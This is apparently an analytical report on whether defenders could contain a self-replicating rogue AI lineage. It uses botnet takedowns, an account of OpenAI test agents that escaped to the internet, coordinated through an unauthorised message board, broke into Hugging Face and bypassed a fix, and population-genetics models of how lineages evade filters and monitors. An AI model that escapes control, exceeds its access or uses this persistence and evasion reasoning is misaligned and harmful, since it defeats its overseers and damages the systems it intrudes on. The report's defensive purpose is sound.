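Cleaning an infected device can be quicker than patching it if the internet provider quarantines the customer. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin and colleagues followed a Dutch provider's customers whose devices were infected with Mirai botnet malware. When the provider quarantined customers and told them why, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days. Sending only an email made no observable difference.

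However, between 58 and 74 per cent of Mirai infections also disappeared among customers who had not been told about them. Mirai lives in a device's memory and does not survive a restart, so some owners removed it by unplugging the device. An AI copy with several gigabytes of weights saved to storage could start up again with the device, so its owner would have to do more than unplug it.

### Abuse reports and court orders

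The speed of most takedowns depends on how quickly hosting companies and domain registrars act on abuse reports. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, requires registrars to review well-founded police reports within 24 hours. Since April 2024 it has also required registrars to act promptly on good evidence of abuse, but it sets no fixed deadline.

Taking down a malicious website can take a week or more. The Swiss project abuse.ch collects reports of websites that distribute malware, and helped take down about 100,000 such sites over ten months in 2018 and early 2019. The sites stayed online for 8.4 days on average, and for more than a month on the three slowest Chinese networks. These figures are old and leave out sites that nobody reported.

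Individual cases are available for AI providers, but no comparable average is. In September 2025, Anthropic detected that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and closed accounts as it found them. An agent that depended on such accounts could therefore lose some copies immediately and others more than a week later.

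Operations that need a court or several police forces take far longer to prepare than to carry out. Britain's National Crime Agency said that it and its partners had spent nearly two years mapping the servers of Emotet, a large botnet, before police seized them in January 2021. It then took another three months to remove the malware from victims' machines. Microsoft moved faster against the TrickBot botnet in October 2020. Less than two weeks after a US court granted its request, it had disabled 94 per cent of the servers it had identified. (Both botnets later returned.)

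Seizing servers worked because those servers controlled the infected machines. If each copy in a lineage ran its own model, there might be no central servers to seize, and defenders could spend two years mapping machines that the copies had long since left.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had started every one of them and they did not copy themselves, so they were not a rogue lineage. The case is still useful because both companies published detailed accounts, which make it possible to time the stages of a real response to AI agents.

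In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates for its detection and response rely on the company's own account. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and on noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Times are in UTC.

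| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run gain internet access that they were not meant to have. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff investigate and let the test continue. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised system offline and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access. |
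| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action takes place, after Hugging Face has cut network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI again. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident. |
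| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the models involved. It finds and stops the last one on 29 July. |

The agents were in Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". The agents' last action was on Monday, so the company probably noticed them that day or late on Sunday. By Thursday it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The whole cycle, from intrusion to repair, took at most five and a half days.

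OpenAI took much longer to notice. The alert that led to a response came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet, and nearly eight weeks after their first unauthorised access in May.

Most of this delay came after staff or security tools had already picked up signs of trouble. A team at OpenAI saw some of the behaviour in late May, but, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognise the significance of the message board. The people who investigated the alert of 27 June decided that the test could continue. At Hugging Face, noze reports, several security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nothing combined them into an alarm of the right severity. The break-in happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within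 minutes on any day.

OpenAI began the first shutdowns about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. Finding everything took ten days, even though OpenAI owned the machines and the models and had the authority to switch them all off.

The incident also shows how quickly a fix can fail. OpenAI's rebuilt system came online early on 6 July, and the agents got past it 47 hours later. The tests had resumed only on 7 July, so the rebuild withstood them for about a day at most. Some of these agents came from a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier way out was still open, which may have taught it where to look.

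It is harder to say how much the defenders did to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July, a day before the last recorded action. Copies in a rogue lineage would not stop because a test had ended, so Hugging Face's 58 hours may underestimate how long a company would need to remove such a lineage.

### Why the slowest stage sets the pace

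Hugging Face could finish in under a week because it owned both the flawed software and the machines running it. JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited inside OpenAI, first received a report of a flaw from OpenAI on 6 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) linked on 28 July to a release that fixed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. JFrog therefore took up to 22 days to publish a fix, which each customer then had to install.

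Defenders might take 14 days to detect a threat on other people's machines, one day to diagnose it, 22 to build a remedy and 43 to deploy it, for a rough cycle of 80 days. The figures come from different samples, so the total is only an illustration. One day for diagnosis is optimistic, but Hugging Face says that AI agents let it analyse the attack in hours instead of days. Diagnosing threats and building remedies twice as fast would shorten the cycle to 68.5 days, while doubling the speed of deployment alone would shorten it to 58.5.

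The slowest stage matters even more when threats keep coming. Defenders can start looking for the next variant while still deploying the last remedy. But if the same people have to complete each deployment before starting the next, they can finish only one every 43 days, however quickly others find and diagnose new variants. Faster detection would then lengthen the queue of remedies without speeding up their deployment.

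### The last unpatched tenth

For an ordinary company, fixing 91 per cent of its machines is a large improvement, but it may not be enough against a self-replicating program, which needs only some vulnerable machines and can keep searching until it finds them.

The 9 per cent tail in the Qualys data amounts to roughly 47 million instances. Many are on the same machines, and most of those machines could not run a useful model. But a lineage of 100,000 copies, the upper end of the range suggested earlier, would need only one suitable machine for every 470 instances.

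Whether the worm could survive on unpatched machines depends on how long each copy lasts. If only 9 per cent of machines are vulnerable and a copy spends as much time on each of the others as on a vulnerable one, it needs about 15 days to produce a successor, rather than 33 hours. A copy that defenders remove after 14 days, the median dwell time, leaves slightly fewer than one successor, so the lineage slowly dies out. A copy that lasts 122 days leaves about eight. The longer survival time seems more likely here, because unpatched machines are probably unmonitored too.

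An agent that can exploit several flaws has more machines to choose from. If each of ten flaws remained unpatched on a random 9 per cent of machines, 61 per cent of machines would have at least one of them. If the same neglected machines had all ten flaws, the figure would still be 9 per cent. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, so the share of vulnerable machines could be several times larger than the share with any single flaw.

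### From days to generations

The table below converts the measured intervals into AI generations of one, three and ten days. One day is close to the generation time of the fastest lineages in the trials by Guan and colleagues, and three and ten days fall within the estimates for groups of television boxes.

The variant in the earlier example, which doubles its carriers' output, needs about ten generations to spread. At one day per generation, it would spread before the median victim had noticed an intruder. At three days per generation, it would take 30 days, still less than the median time for a full fix. At ten days per generation, it would take 100 days, and only intruders as stealthy as spies usually have that long. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage needs about 72 generations, so even at one day per generation it would take longer than the median full fix.

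These comparisons apply to variants that spread by leaving more successors. OpenAI's agents worked together to get around a remedy in about a day, without reproducing.

| Interval | Days | Generations at 1 day each | At 3 days | At 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: second alert to first shutdowns | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Hugging Face: first data obtained to last action | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
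| Malware website stays online (mean, 2018–19) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| One known-exploited flaw on one machine: detection to fix (median) | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI: second alert to last model shutdown | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 |
| OpenAI: renewed internet access to second alert | 11.5 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Intruder goes unnoticed (median) | 14 | 14 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Organisation fully fixes a known-exploited flaw (median) | 43 | 43 | 14 | 4.3 |
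| Spy goes unnoticed (median) | 122 | 122 | 41 | 12 |
| Intruder using BRICKSTORM goes unnoticed (longest cases) | about 400 | 400 | 133 | 40 |
| Police prepare the Emotet takedown | about 730 | 730 | 243 | 73 |

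## When does a population under attack adapt in time, and when does it die out?

A shrinking population survives if it produces a variant that can grow under the new conditions before it dies out. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. The chance of rescue depends mainly on the population's starting size, how often its members produce such a variant and how fast it shrinks. In an example worked out below, a rogue lineage of 10,000 copies shrinks by 20 per cent per generation. Its chance of rescue is 8 per cent if one copy in 100,000 produces a suitable variant each generation, and 59 per cent if one in 10,000 does. If defenders make it shrink by 30 per cent per generation instead, both chances may fall almost to zero.

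### A race against falling numbers

Suppose a new monitoring tool catches the copies that send the most data. Copies that send less survive better, so the average amount sent falls each generation, but the lineage shrinks in the meantime. *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments* describes a model of this process that Holt and Gomulkiewicz first published in 1995. In the model, a sudden change moves the best value of an inherited trait away from the population's average, and average fitness (surviving offspring per member) drops below 1. Selection then closes a fixed fraction of the gap each generation. The population shrinks until average fitness rises back above 1 and then recovers, so a graph of its size over time is U-shaped.

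Average fitness in the model is

W = W_max × exp[−d² ÷ 2(V + ω)],

where d is the gap, V is the variance of the trait, and ω is larger when selection is weaker. The fraction of the gap that closes per generation is h²V ÷ (V + ω), where h², the heritability, is the share of the variance that offspring inherit.

For example, suppose V = 1 (so that the gap is in standard deviations), ω = 9, h² = 0.5 and W_max = 1.2. The gap then closes by 5 per cent per generation. A population of 10,000 that starts three standard deviations from the best value falls to about 3,200 after nine generations and then grows again. If h² is 0.25 instead, it falls to about 1,100. If h² is 0.5 but the gap starts at five standard deviations, the population falls to about five members before average fitness passes 1.

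Even those five recover in the equations, because the equations leave out chance. Real populations that small often die out through bad luck, so Holt and Gomulkiewicz set a critical size below which they treat extinction as a serious risk. Even a large population can therefore be in danger if the change is severe enough.

### The chance that one variant arrives in time

This model suits traits that change in small steps. Many security fixes are closer to all-or-nothing, since a patch either stops a copy or doesn't. *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr and Unckless, 2008) analysed the case where a single change can save the population.

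The population starts with N₀ members. Each ordinary member leaves 1 − r successors on average, so the population shrinks by a fraction r per generation. Each member produces a rescuing variant with probability u per generation. The expected number of rescuing variants is N₀u in the first generation, N₀u(1 − r) in the second, and so on, for a total of N₀u ÷ r before the population dies out.

Most of these variants die out by chance while they are still rare. If a variant has an advantage s over the ordinary type, it leaves about 1 + s − r successors, and its line survives with a probability of about 2(s − r). (The factor of 2 depends on how unevenly members reproduce, and Desai and Fisher's model, described earlier, leaves it out.) Multiplying the two results gives the expected number of successful variants, and the chance of at least one is

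P = 1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r) ÷ r].

The formula applies only if s is greater than r, because otherwise the variant's numbers fall too. The decline rate r appears twice because a faster decline both reduces the number of variants and makes each less likely to survive. In one of the paper's examples, a population of 10,000 produces variants at a rate of one in a million, each with an advantage of 3 per cent. The chance of rescue is 3.9 per cent if the population shrinks by 1 per cent per generation, but only 1.0 per cent if it shrinks by 2 per cent.

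Some members may already have the variant when the attack begins. If their share of the population is p₀, and p₀ is small, the formula becomes

P = 1 − exp[−2N₀(s − r)(p₀ + u/r)].

Existing variants are more likely than new mutations to rescue a population when p₀ is greater than u/r (Orr and Unckless, 2014, *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*). In the example with a 1 per cent decline, existing variants alone give a 2.2 per cent chance of rescue if they previously reduced their carriers' fitness by 1 per cent, and 10.5 per cent if they had no effect on fitness.

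However, Tanaka and Wahl (2022) found in *Surviving environmental change* that medium-sized populations can face the greatest risk of extinction when the variant that would help them survive was slightly harmful before the change. Such a variant can become common by luck in a small population, and a large population usually contains a few copies, but selection may have removed it from a medium-sized one. This pattern can take 100,000 generations to develop at the mutation rate they used, so it would not appear in a young AI lineage.

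### Tests with yeast and bacteria

In 2009, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez began testing these ideas by exposing hundreds of yeast populations to salt concentrations that normally kill yeast. The review *Evolutionary rescue* cites their experiments as evidence that a population's starting size affects whether it survives.

*Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports a later experiment that measured this effect in bacteria. After 86 hours of exposure to the antibiotic streptomycin, three of the 47 small populations, in 0.2 millilitres of liquid, had survived, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones, in 1.5 millilitres.

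These results roughly agree with Orr and Unckless's formula. The large populations had 7.5 times the volume of the small ones, and so presumably about 7.5 times as many cells. Given the survival rate of the small populations, the formula predicts that about 19 of the large ones would survive, and 25 did. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the prediction is based on only three surviving small populations.

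### Ten thousand copies under a takedown campaign

Suppose a rogue lineage has 10,000 copies and defenders remove them faster than they reproduce, so the number of ordinary copies falls by 20 per cent per generation. At first, no copy can resist the campaign. A rescuing variant leaves 37.5 per cent more successors than an ordinary copy under the same conditions, and copies don't share what they discover.

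Multiplying is more accurate than subtracting at rates this high. The variant leaves an average of 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.10 successors, so its numbers grow by 10 per cent per generation. The approximation 2(s − r) is also too rough. Tanaka and Wahl replace it with the solution of π = 1 − exp(−mπ), where π is the chance that the variant's line survives and m is its average number of successors. For m = 1.10, π is 17.6 per cent.

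The table shows the chance of rescue for two values of u and four rates of decline.

| Decline per generation | Successors per variant copy | Rescue if u = 1 in 100,000 | Rescue if u = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 30% | 97% |
| 20% | 1.10 | 8% | 59% |
| 25% | 1.03 | 2% | 21% |
| 30% | 0.96 | almost none | almost none |

A slightly faster takedown helps a great deal here because the variant is only partly resistant. Once ordinary copies decline by more than about 27 per cent per generation, the variant declines too. Faster removal would help less if the variant could avoid the campaign completely and always grew by 10 per cent. Doubling the rate of decline from 20 to 40 per cent would then lower the chance of rescue from 59 to 36 per cent for the higher u, and from 8 to 4 per cent for the lower.

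A fast response matters most at the start. If the population shrinks by 20 per cent each generation, about half of new variants arise in the first three generations, or roughly four days at the worm's pace of 33 hours per generation. A decline this fast would be hard to achieve. Organisations that patch with a half-life of 15.5 days, as in the Qualys data, close only about 6 per cent of fixable flaws per generation, and a patch does not necessarily remove copies already running.

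The results also depend on the assumption that copies don't share discoveries. If a copy with a useful discovery always told the others before defenders removed it, rescue would require only that one variant arise. With a 20 per cent decline, the chances of rescue would then rise from 8 to 39 per cent and from 59 to 99 per cent. These are upper limits, because some messages would arrive too late or not work for their recipients.

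Crowding would make a population less likely to adapt in time. Orr and Unckless found this when they simulated populations whose growth slowed as they approached their maximum size. Most variants arise early, when such a population is still crowded and a new variant has little room to grow. A lineage that had already filled most of the machines available to it might be in this position.

### What a rescue would look like to defenders

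During a rescue, the total population can keep falling long after the successful variant starts to grow. Suppose one of the 10,000 copies has the variant when the campaign begins, and its descendants survive. By the method in Orr and Unckless's 2014 paper, the expected population falls to about 100 after 26 generations, or 36 days, before it starts to rise. It then takes another 72 days to return to 10,000. Defenders who ended the campaign after removing 99 per cent of the copies would stop just as the lineage began to recover.

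Defenders would do better to check whether any kind of copy is increasing than to rely on the total number of copies, because copies with a resistant variant already make up most of the population when the total reaches its lowest point.

*Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* compares populations with and without a new mutation and finds that evolution barely delays extinction in those that die out anyway. Under the campaign above, ordinary copies should be almost gone after 41 generations, or about 57 days. If many copies remained well after that, defenders could reasonably suspect a rescue, a group of machines the campaign had missed, or a continuing supply of new copies.

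### When conditions keep getting worse

Some threats build up gradually, as when defenders keep making a filter stricter. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modelled this kind of change in 1993, and Lynch extended the work with Reinhard Bürger in 1995. Bürger and Krall explain the approach in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (2004). In these models, the best value of a trait moves by a fixed amount k per generation, and the population's average lags behind it.

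Selection closes a fraction f of the gap in each generation, with

f = V_G ÷ (V_G + V_S).

Here V_G is the inherited part of the trait's variance, and V_S is larger when selection is weaker. Each generation, selection closes gap × f of the gap, and the target's movement adds k. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, so it settles at k/f.

A lasting gap reduces average fitness by the factor exp[−gap² ÷ 2(V_G + V_S)]. If each member would leave b surviving offspring under ideal conditions, the population can replace itself only while b times this factor is at least 1. The largest gap it can tolerate is therefore √[2(V_G + V_S) ln b]. Multiplying that by f gives the fastest change it can follow:

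k_c = V_G × √[2 ln b ÷ (V_G + V_S)].

When V_G is much smaller than V_S, this is close to the published formula, V_G√(2 ln b ÷ V_S). Both versions ignore a smaller loss of fitness from members varying around the average, which occurs even when the average is right.

Above the critical rate k_c, the gap keeps growing until the population can no longer replace itself. As its numbers fall, it loses inherited variation, so it adapts more slowly and falls further behind.

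In this formula, the critical rate depends more on inherited variation than on reproduction. Doubling V_G almost doubles the critical rate when V_G is small, but doubling b from two offspring to four raises it by only 41 per cent. Defenders tightening a filter might therefore gain more by first removing the most unusual copies than by slowing every copy's reproduction to a similar degree.

### A population can look healthy while it falls behind

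With V_G = 0.5, V_S = 10 and b = 2, the critical rate is 0.18 units per generation, or about 15 per cent of a standard deviation if the trait's total variance is 1.5. If conditions change twice as fast as that, a population at its maximum size of 10,000 stays there for about 14 generations, because its members can still more than replace themselves. It then dies out in about 17 more. At the worm's pace, defenders would see no fall in numbers for nearly three weeks and might wrongly conclude that tightening the filter had failed.

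As a rough rule for natural populations, Bürger and Krall suggest that even a large population may not last long if the best value of a trait shifts by 10 per cent or more of the trait's standard deviation each generation. Populations of up to a few hundred individuals are in danger at just a few per cent. Nobody has measured the variation in an AI lineage, so it is unclear whether the same percentages would apply.

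The models also assume that individuals cannot adjust during their lifetimes, which describes AI agents poorly. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) adds this ability to the calculation. If copies could adjust to 80 per cent of each environmental change without inheriting anything, inherited change would only have to cover the remaining 20 per cent. The lineage could then tolerate environmental change about five times as fast, provided that adjusting did little to reduce its survival and replication.

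The assumption of a bell-shaped fitness curve also favours the population. Under this curve, members slightly closer to the target always do noticeably better, so selection keeps moving the average towards the target however far behind it is. A filter that blocks every copy below some threshold equally has no such effect, because a copy that nearly passes does no better than one that fails badly, unless the filter gives the agent some information about how close it came.

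The formula also describes traits that depend on many small inherited differences. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) uses a different model of gradual deterioration, in which single mutations can have large effects. That model may be more relevant to AI lineages, where one rewritten script can change a copy's behaviour completely.

### Slow change and earlier exposure

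Bell and Gonzalez also used yeast to study the speed of change. According to McGill University, where they worked, they used a robot that ran for several months to follow more than 2,000 populations under different levels of salt stress. Whether a population survived depended on how severe and how fast the change was, and on how much salt the yeast had been exposed to before. Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, likewise found that rescue depended on slower environmental change.

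When countermeasures tighten slowly, a population stays large for longer and has more chances to produce a useful variant. Partial adaptations can also become useful. Suppose a script needs two changes to survive the strictest version of a filter but only one to survive a milder version. If defenders introduce the milder version first, copies with one change can multiply, and some of their many descendants may acquire the other. If defenders start with the strictest version, a copy needs both changes at once.

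In *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change depends upon the history*, Gonzalez and Bell kept hundreds of populations of two yeast species in a range of nonlethal salt concentrations before the sudden change. This earlier stress affected the populations' chance of adapting in time to survive. For defenders, this is a reason not to test a weak form of a countermeasure on a live lineage, although a test might also reveal faults that would otherwise make the countermeasure fail.

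### Shrinking lineages that never run out

A population can also last without adapting at all. In the source-sink model from Cadotte, mentioned earlier, an authorised population of agents keeps producing unauthorised copies that cannot sustain themselves. If H is the number of authorised agents and U the number of unauthorised ones, then

next H = aH and next U = bU + cH.

Here the authorised population, H, grows by a factor of a each generation, with a greater than 1. Each authorised agent also produces c unauthorised copies per generation, and each unauthorised copy leaves b unauthorised successors, with b below 1. In the long run, the ratio of the unauthorised population, U, to H settles at c ÷ (a − b), and both populations grow at the same rate.

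For example, suppose the authorised population grows by 5 per cent per generation, one agent in 1,000 produces an escaped copy, and each escaped copy leaves 0.75 successors on average. When there are 100,000 authorised agents, there will be about 333 unauthorised ones. Halving the number of successors to 0.375 cuts this to 148, and halving the number of escapes cuts it to 167. But in both cases the unauthorised population still grows by 5 per cent per generation, because the number of escapes rises with the authorised population.

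This result assumes that the rates stay constant, that the unauthorised copies neither help nor hinder one another, and that they do not affect the authorised population. Unlimited growth also requires a source that keeps growing.

Resupply also gives a lineage more opportunities for rescue. In the earlier example, where ten new copies arrive per generation and each copy leaves 0.75 successors on average, the population stays at about 40. If one copy in 10,000 produced a variant that grew by 10 per cent per generation, the lineage would have about a 17 per cent chance of such a variant becoming established within a year at the worm's pace. Without resupply, 40 copies would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of rescue before they died out.

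Two unauthorised lineages can sustain each other. Cadotte gives the example of one lineage that supplies login credentials while another supplies computing capacity. In the model, each unit of a lineage leaves 0.75 successors per generation when the other lineage is absent and up to 1.5 when it is abundant. Starting from one unit each, the two lineages grow to a combined 128 units in 15 generations, whereas either one alone would shrink to about 0.01. But if both start at a quarter of a unit or less, both decline. Defenders could therefore make both lineages decline by making them rare enough at the same time, without having to eliminate either at once. The model puts no limit on growth, so it shows how growth could start but not how large the lineages could become.

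### When two effective controls fail by taking turns

Cadotte's most surprising result is about defenders who switch between two controls. Suppose some copies run on rented servers and others on home devices, and every copy stops running after one generation. Under control A, server copies leave no successors, while each home copy leaves two successors on servers. Under control B, home copies leave no successors, while each server copy leaves two on home devices.

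If 100 home copies face control A permanently, they leave 200 server copies, which leave no copies of their own. Control B would eliminate the 100 home copies even sooner. But if defenders alternate between A and B each generation, starting with A, the 100 home copies become 200 on servers, then 400 on home devices, and keep doubling. After ten generations there are more than 100,000 copies, although none has changed.

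The effect also occurs under less extreme rules. If the combinations that produced no successors instead produce 0.1 each, either control alone shrinks the population by about 45 per cent per generation in the long run, but alternating them still doubles it every generation.

The result requires each control to move copies to where the other is weak, and defenders to switch about once per generation. Defenders who changed controls monthly would avoid this effect against a lineage with 33-hour generations, since each control would last about 22 generations. Against television boxes with 30-day generations, a monthly switch would come close to the dangerous timing. The effect would be weaker if copies reproduced at different times, because some would then be on the wrong type of machine at each switch.

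In the milder version, keeping each control in place for at least two generations is enough to make the population die out, although it may grow briefly along the way. Cadotte also gives a more general test. Defenders assign each type of copy a fixed weight and check that every control reduces the weighted total by at least some fixed percentage per generation. If so, the population declines regardless of the order in which defenders switch controls.

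Using both controls at once may be simpler. If copying could happen only when both controls permitted it, each copy in the milder version would leave 0.2 successors, and the population would shrink by 80 per cent per generation. Doctors combine drugs for a similar reason, since a microbe that can survive one drug must still survive the other.

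## How soon did microbes, insects and weeds resist the chemicals used against them?

Since 1910, people have used dozens of new drugs and pesticides against microbes, insects and weeds. Resistance first appeared anywhere from two weeks to 52 years after a chemical came into use, with a median of four years for classes of antibiotics. The number of genetic changes that resistance requires and whether some members of the population already have them explain more of this range than population size does.

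### Twelve cases

The most consistent dates are for antibiotics. In *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development*, Stennett, Back and Race (2022) searched the literature on 38 classes for the first treatment of an infection and the first report of resistant bacteria from a patient. Resistance appeared within two years of the first treatment in 11 classes and took ten years or more in nine. Nobody has yet reported resistance in patients for two of the classes.

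In the table, the dates for penicillin, vancomycin and the phenazines come from Stennett and colleagues' search. *About Antibiotic Resistance*, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the dates for the other three antibiotics, measured from each drug's approval or release. The second date is when researchers found resistant virus in patients, for the antivirals, or a resistant population in the field, for the insects and the weed. Bt maize carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant produce a protein toxic to some insects.

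| Chemical | Target | Introduced | First resistance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevirapine | HIV | first day of treatment | day 14 | 2 weeks |
| Methicillin | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1960 | 1960 | under a year |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 2015 | 2015 | under a year |
| Daptomycin | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 2003 | 2004 | 1 year |
| Zidovudine (AZT) alone | HIV | 1987 | 1989 | 2 years |
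| DDT | houseflies in Sweden | about 1944 | 1946 | 2 years |
| Bt maize | fall armyworm in Puerto Rico | 2003 | 2006 | 3 years |
| Penicillin | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1941 | 1945 | 4 years |
| Amantadine | influenza A | 1966 | 1980 | 14 years |
| Glyphosate | ryegrass in Australia | 1974 | 1996 | 22 years |
| Vancomycin | various bacteria | 1958 | 1987 | 29 years |
| Phenazines | various bacteria | 1962 | 2014 | 52 years |

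The nevirapine figure is not strictly comparable with the others because it is for individual patients and they are for the whole world. A drug can fail in one patient within weeks even if nobody publishes a report of it for two years.

### How far to trust the dates

Some of these gaps depend heavily on the starting point. Daptomycin's is one year counted from the drug's approval, but Stennett and colleagues give six years for its class because they count from the first trials in 1999 to a report in 2005. *Hybrid Nanosystems of Antibiotics with Metal Nanoparticles* dates vancomycin's introduction to 1972 and the first resistant bacteria to 1979, which shortens the gap from 29 years to seven.

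Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020), in *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, tried to trace the dates in widely cited antibiotic timelines to the original reports and could not verify many of them. Taken at face value, those timelines show resistance appearing sooner after introduction for newer drugs. They found the same trend for antifungal drugs, whose dates they could mostly trace. Stennett and colleagues' data also show it, with a median time to resistance of five years for classes first used before 1970 and three years for later ones.

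Faster evolution is only one possible reason that resistance to newer drugs has been reported sooner. Witzany and colleagues point out that laboratories look for resistance more carefully now than they used to, so they may have missed early cases of resistance to older drugs. Many newer drugs are also variations on older ones, so microbes that resist the old drug may already resist the new one.

Resistance can even appear before a drug is in general use. In 1940, a year before doctors first treated a patient with penicillin, researchers found an enzyme that destroys it. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* mentions four resistant strains from patients in 1942. For the antifungal drug fluconazole, CDC lists resistance in 1988 and approval in 1990.

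DNA preserved in Yukon permafrost for 30,000 years includes genes for resistance to penicillin-like drugs, tetracycline and vancomycin. Microbes in soil make many of the substances that people later turned into antibiotics, so neighbouring microbes had long been under pressure to evolve resistance. People were exposed early too, and *Antimicrobial Peptides as Anti-Infective Agents in Pre-Post-Antibiotic Era?* describes traces of tetracyclines in Sudanese skeletons from around 350 to 550 AD, probably from contaminated grain.

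A first report of resistance is also a poor guide to when a chemical stops being useful. Trials of the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), approved in 1999, found resistant virus in about 1 per cent of treated adults. The drug kept working for most patients until a resistant strain of H1N1 influenza spread around the world from the winter of 2007–08. Amantadine stayed useful even longer, as resistance became common only in the early 2000s, more than 20 years after the first resistant viruses in the table.

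Lists of when resistance first appeared also leave out the chemicals that never failed. Including the two of Stennett and colleagues' classes without resistance raises the median only from 4 to 4.5 years, but the omission matters more for particular species. *Staphylococcus aureus* resisted penicillin within four years, and pneumococci did so in the 1960s. Yet doctors have used penicillin for some 80 years against syphilis and group A streptococcus, which causes strep throat, without finding an established resistant strain of either. A single date for penicillin would suggest that the drug failed in the 1940s, although it still works against some infections.

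### HIV in two to four weeks

Nevirapine blocks the enzyme that HIV uses to copy its genes into DNA. *Viral dynamics in human immunodeficiency virus type 1 infection* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 1995) reports on four patients who added it to one or two older drugs. Within two to four weeks, resistant virus had replaced almost all of the original virus in each patient's blood. In one patient, none of the 80 samples of the enzyme's gene from a week before treatment showed resistance. After 14 days of treatment 45 of 72 samples did, and after 28 days all 57 did.

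This speed follows from the number of viruses, their error rate and the strength of selection. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, put the number of cells that HIV infects in an untreated patient at about 100 million a day. Each infection involves copying nearly 10,000 bases (genetic letters), with about three errors per 100,000 bases. Two-thirds of the errors replace one base with another. The number of replacements at any given position is therefore

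10⁸ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 2/3 = 2,000 per day.

A base can change into any of three others, so each particular change arises about 670 times a day if all three are equally likely. One such change can be enough to resist nevirapine, so a patient produces hundreds of resistant viruses every day before taking the first pill. Coffin (1995) argued in *HIV population dynamics in vivo* that doctors had to plan treatment assuming that resistant viruses were already there.

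Without the drug, these viruses usually reproduce slightly less well than the others, which keeps them rare. Their share settles at the mutation rate divided by their reproductive disadvantage. If that disadvantage is 1 per cent, they make up one virus in 1,500, and a test of 80 samples would almost certainly miss them.

Treatment then gives the resistant virus the advantage. In Wei and colleagues' patients, the original virus declined at 0.35 per day, halving every two days, while the resistant virus grew at 0.27 per day. The ratio of resistant to original virus therefore grew as e^(0.62t), with t in days, roughly doubling every day. The table shows how long a resistant virus would take to spread at this rate.

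| Disadvantage before treatment | Share at the start | Days to reach half | Days to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 in 1,500 | 12 | 19 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 15,000 | 16 | 23 |
| Only one day's new mutants exist | 1 in 150,000 | 19 | 27 |

These results fit the patient in whom 62 per cent of samples were resistant on day 14. The test is only partly independent, because the starting shares come from other research but the growth rates come from the same four patients.

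A tenfold error in the starting share shifts the result by less than four days. This matters because estimates of HIV's mutation rate vary. Virology Blog's *A huge host contribution to virus mutation rates* (2015) reports one about three times as high as the figure used here, which would bring resistance forward by less than two days. A second estimate was 44 times as high as that, but it includes mutations in viruses too damaged to reproduce.

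Ho and colleagues (1995), in *Rapid turnover of plasma virions and CD4 lymphocytes in HIV-1 infection*, also found rapid turnover of virus, using a drug that blocks a different enzyme than nevirapine does. The amount of virus halved every 2.1 days. Coffin considered this turnover even more important than the mutation rate as a source of variation.

One resistant virus sometimes replaced another. In one of Wei and colleagues' patients, about 70 per cent of the virus had one resistance mutation by day 14, but a different mutation had largely displaced it by day 28. By day 84 most viruses had a combination of two mutations, and by day 288 another single mutation had replaced them all. The drug's benefits took longer to disappear than the original virus did, with levels of virus and immune cells returning to where they had started after six to 20 weeks.

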